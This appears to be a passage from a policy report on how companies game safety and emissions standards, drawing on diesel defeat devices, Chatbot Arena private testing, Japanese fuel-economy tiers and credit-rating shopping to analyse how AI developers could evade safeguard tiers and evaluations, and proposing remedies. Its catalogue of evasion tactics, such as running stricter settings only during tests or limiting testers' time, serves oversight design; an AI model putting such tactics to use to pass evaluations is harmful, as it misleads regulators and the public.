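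Testing also changed after the scandal. The EPA began screening for defeat devices within a week of accusing Volkswagen, and the EU added road tests, surprise tests and a right for recognised outside groups to run their own tests. The road tests appear to have worked. Before them, diesel cars certified to the EU's two most recent standards averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel vehicle had passed a road test with a limit of 168 milligrams. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports roadside measurements showing that new diesels now emit almost as little as petrol cars. The auditors still warned that manufacturers might tune cars to the new test, which doesn't cover temperatures below −7°C.

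### Tuning a product to a test it knows

Companies can also get misleading scores without breaking any rule. Between 2001 and 2016, the carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars fell by almost 31% in official tests but by only about 9% on the road. According to the European Court of Auditors, manufacturers used flexibilities in the tests, such as choosing particular tyres, adjusting the brakes and disconnecting electrical equipment. They could also test a new model many times in their own laboratories before inviting the official testers to watch.

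AI developers have done something similar with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one the public could use. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that had complained about its treatment, but they based their findings on two million comparisons.

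Testing many versions of a safeguard and choosing the best score inflates the result, even when every version is equally good. Suppose a safeguard must stop at least 95% of 200 harmful requests, and a company's safeguard really stops 93%. The safeguard has about a one in six chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten equally good versions, each on a fresh set of requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 84%.

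The ten versions would help less if they tended to pass and fail together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions a published lead can withstand, and finds that the answer can depend on how closely the versions' scores are related. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions were hidden or how closely their scores are related. On another public ranking, 391 of 394 claims that one model beat the next lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden versions.

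Training on the test's own material also raises scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A safeguard trained on the attacks in last year's official test could improve as much on similar attacks but hardly at all on new ones. If its score drops sharply on new requests while an old, unchanged classifier's score does not, that suggests it was trained this way.

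Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. A safety regulator should count every attempt at the official test and make the company name the exact version before testing starts. It could also require the safeguard to pass again on new requests. The safeguard that really stops 93% would pass twice in a row only about one time in 36, but a second round would also fail some good safeguards by chance.

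### Stopping at a convenient boundary

Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets fell in steps. A car just below 1,520 kilograms had to travel 13 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while one at 1,520 only had to travel 10.5. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined new models sold between 2001 and 2013 and found large clusters exactly at the weights where the target dropped. At 1,520 kilograms there were almost four times as many models as they would have expected without the step.

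Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, to qualify for an easier target. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the rule worked against its own purpose. They also put other road users in more danger, a harm Ito and Sallee valued at roughly $1 billion a year. The clusters moved when the government moved the steps, which is the best evidence that the rule caused them.

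For AI, the nearest equivalent to a car's weight is the amount of computing used in training. A developer could stop just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, although the European Commission could still designate its model as a systemic risk. Direct tests of dangerous ability are harder to exploit this way. If a developer really makes its model worse at virology to stay in a lower tier, the public is safer and the rule has worked. But a developer could also lower only the measured score, for example by giving its testers too little time to find out what the model can do.

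The clusters were easy to see on a graph because there were thousands of car models. A regulator overseeing only a few frontier developers would have to look at individual cases, such as a model that scores just under the line on the official test but far above it on similar ones. The regulator could limit gaming by using several tests and running them itself. Having only three or four levels makes gaming worse, because each step changes a company's obligations a great deal, but tests can't reliably distinguish many more levels.

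The clearest AI dispute so far is about what a tier requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused the company of omitting safeguards that its own framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

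The accusation is not a finding, and California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. In OpenAI's favour, its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that the company had no definitive proof that the model reached the High threshold but chose the higher tier as a precaution. OpenAI then read that tier's requirements narrowly, however, which it could do because it had written them. A regulator could prevent this by writing the requirements itself and settling any ambiguity before release.

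### Choosing a lenient grader

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans, divided the bundles into slices with different levels of risk, and sold the slices to investors. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities. Issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so they could look for the agency with the laxest criteria. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices, nearly a third of which it had rated AAA, its top rating.

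*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech 2010) describes research by Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz on whether this "rating shopping" contributed to the crisis. Slices with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded within a year than those with several, and their ratings fell further. In December 2005 the rating agency S&P put slices of 18 deals under review after updating its criteria, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. We would expect this if issuers had picked S&P for its leniency, though Benmelech calls the evidence only suggestive.

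*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, however, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping were the whole problem, the slices with two ratings should have defaulted less often. The paper's alternative explanation is "catering", in which agencies relax their standards to keep up with competitors. A regulator worried only about shopping might require two audits of every safeguard, but both auditors may be lenient if they compete for the same developers' business.

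S&P also gave issuers a tool that identified "excess collateral", meaning more backing than the rating required, which issuers could then remove. In the loan-backed deals that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, the underlying loans had an average rating of about B, far below AAA, yet more than 70% of the securities by value received AAA. A regulator that let developers run its official test without limit would give them a similar tool. They could loosen each safeguard until it only just passed, so any error in the test would affect every company at once.

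AI developers mostly choose and pay their own outside testers, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. This gives developers the same incentive to pick lenient testers, though it doesn't show that any have. The best remedy is for the regulator to assign testers and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat audit experiment. Until then, the regulator could at least require developers to disclose every tester they hired, including any they dropped before the final report. A tester deserves a closer look if its clients almost always pass and the safeguards it approved then fail under other testers.

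### Claiming a looser tier

Trusted access gives people a reason to lie about who they are or what they are doing. For example, an operator could describe a general chatbot as a research tool. The developer may not check such claims carefully, because a customer it approves is likely to be happier and spend more. A verified laboratory could also resell its access.

Licences for radioactive materials show how weak such checks can be. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence. The commission issued one within 28 days, without visiting the company or meeting anyone from it. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them dozens of devices containing radioactive material. They also applied in Maryland, but withdrew the application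 after state officials said they would have to inspect the premises first.

Maryland's visit was a stronger check because a fake company can fill in a form much more easily than it can produce a laboratory. An AI developer could call an institution on its publicly listed number and ask whether the applicant works there. It could also watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as questions about industrial control systems from someone approved for vaccine research. Regulators could borrow GAO's method and send each developer fictitious applications every year. If a developer claims to reject 90% of bad applications but approves eight of 20 fictitious ones, its check is much weaker than it claims.

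### Meeting the level on paper

A company may be able to meet the wording of a requirement with a safeguard that stops very little. Suppose a regulator judges strictness by the number of requests a company blocks. In the opening example, the high setting blocked about 50,100 requests, 99 of them harmful, and the low setting blocked about 570, 70 of them harmful. The company could stay on low and also block 49,500 harmless requests that contain certain alarming words. Its total would then be close to the high setting's, but it would still miss 30 harmful requests instead of one.

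Narrowing the list of blocked topics is harder to notice. An operator can remove toxicology from the list and leave the classifier on high, with the same threshold and the same scores on the remaining topics. Carmakers did something comparable with diesel cars that passed the emissions test. The ICCT reported that nearly 50 models weakened or switched off their emissions controls in the cold. A regulator can prevent operators from narrowing the list by setting it itself and testing each topic separately.

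A company could also loosen the setting after approval. Until the reforms that followed the Volkswagen scandal, European authorities did little to check cars once they had approved a model. Software is much easier to change than a car, and a company could tighten its setting again before a scheduled inspection. Many changes are legitimate, as Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards seems to have been. The rule should therefore allow changes but require the company to report each one in advance, or within hours in an emergency. If a change loosens a safeguard, the company should also have to include new test results.

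### What adjustable levels make worse

A single fixed requirement, such as the same pass mark for every chatbot, would also invite gaming. The table compares this kind of requirement with a system of adjustable settings and tiers.

| Way of gaming | Effect of adjustable levels | Where there is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running a stricter setting during the test | Worse: the company can already switch settings by account | Cars |
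| Tuning to the test | Slightly worse: each setting is another version to try | Cars, chatbot rankings |
| Staying just inside an easier tier | Worse: a single requirement has no tiers | Cars; one disputed AI case about a tier's requirements |
| Choosing a lenient grader | About the same | Credit ratings, with conflicting results |
| Claiming to be a trusted user | Worse: a single requirement has no looser tier to claim | Radioactive materials licences |
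| Blocking easy harmless requests | About the same | Inferred from how classifiers work |
| Narrowing the list of topics | About the same | Cars, by analogy |
| Loosening after approval | Worse: the change is quick and easy to reverse | Inferred from how settings work |

Tiers and adjustable settings cause most of the added trouble. Tiers give companies boundaries to dispute and looser categories to claim, while adjustable settings let them change their behaviour quickly. A regulator can adopt one without the other. For example, if it required adjustable settings but set the same minimum for every public chatbot, companies would have no tier to argue about.

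Removing the tiers would also cause problems. Ito and Sallee simulated a flat fuel-economy standard for Japan and found that the weight-based one was more efficient, even though it led carmakers to make cars heavier, unless carmakers could trade credits. The flat standard was much harder for some cars to meet than for others. Similarly, a flat safeguard level would be too strict for a homework helper or too loose for a frontier model, and trading credits would not work for AI safeguards.

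### Which remedies would work

Random checks are the best remedy for cheating on the test and loosening safeguards afterwards. The unannounced check described earlier, which uses 50 requests, detects a switch from high to medium about 89% of the time. If a company secretly ran medium on one day in ten, a year of weekly checks on random days would have about a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If the company knew the dates, the chance would be close to zero. The same is true if it could recognise the inspector's accounts, so regulators should let outside researchers run checks too. Those researchers need legal protection, because sending harmful requests would normally break a company's terms of use.

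Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the violations regulators miss. If a looser setting earns a company $50 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, a fine below $500 million leaves cheating profitable on average. Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties in the United States came to $4.3 billion, or about $7,300 for each affected American car. Nolan reported that penalties under California's SB 53 could run into the millions, which is little to a company with billions in revenue.

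A large maximum fine has no effect if nobody imposes it. By early 2019, EU governments had not fined any carmaker for breaching the vehicle approval rules, although some had used consumer or commercial law. The EU has since given the Commission power to impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle when national authorities do not act. Fines also don't fix the original problem, and repairs may fix only part of it. In one set of tests on nine recalled diesel cars, the repairs cut nitrogen oxide emissions by only 25% on average. A regulator should therefore retest a repaired safeguard before accepting it.

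Penalties for false statements are especially useful because a regulator can often prove a statement false more easily than it can prove a safeguard too weak. SB 53 already forbids misleading statements about compliance. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that a vague promise is hard to call false. A company can always defend "we applied appropriate safeguards", but "we ran classifier version 14 at the high setting for all public accounts in June" is either true or false.

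Employees can reveal what no outside test would show, such as an instruction to stop testing a model once its score approached the next tier. SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation, but protection may not be enough. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to make rewards worth trying. Rewards would help less when only two or three people know about the gaming. Some reports will also be mistaken, so an inspector has to be able to check them.

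Requiring companies to report false blocks alongside misses exposes those that block harmless requests to look strict. The company on the low setting that blocked 49,500 extra harmless requests would have to report a false-block rate of about 5% and a miss rate of 30%, both worse than the medium setting's rates. Companies have to report these rates separately for each subject, as in the draft rules for biology. The rates also have to come from the regulator's own test requests, because a company that chose its own could pick harmful requests that were easy to catch and harmless ones that no classifier would flag.
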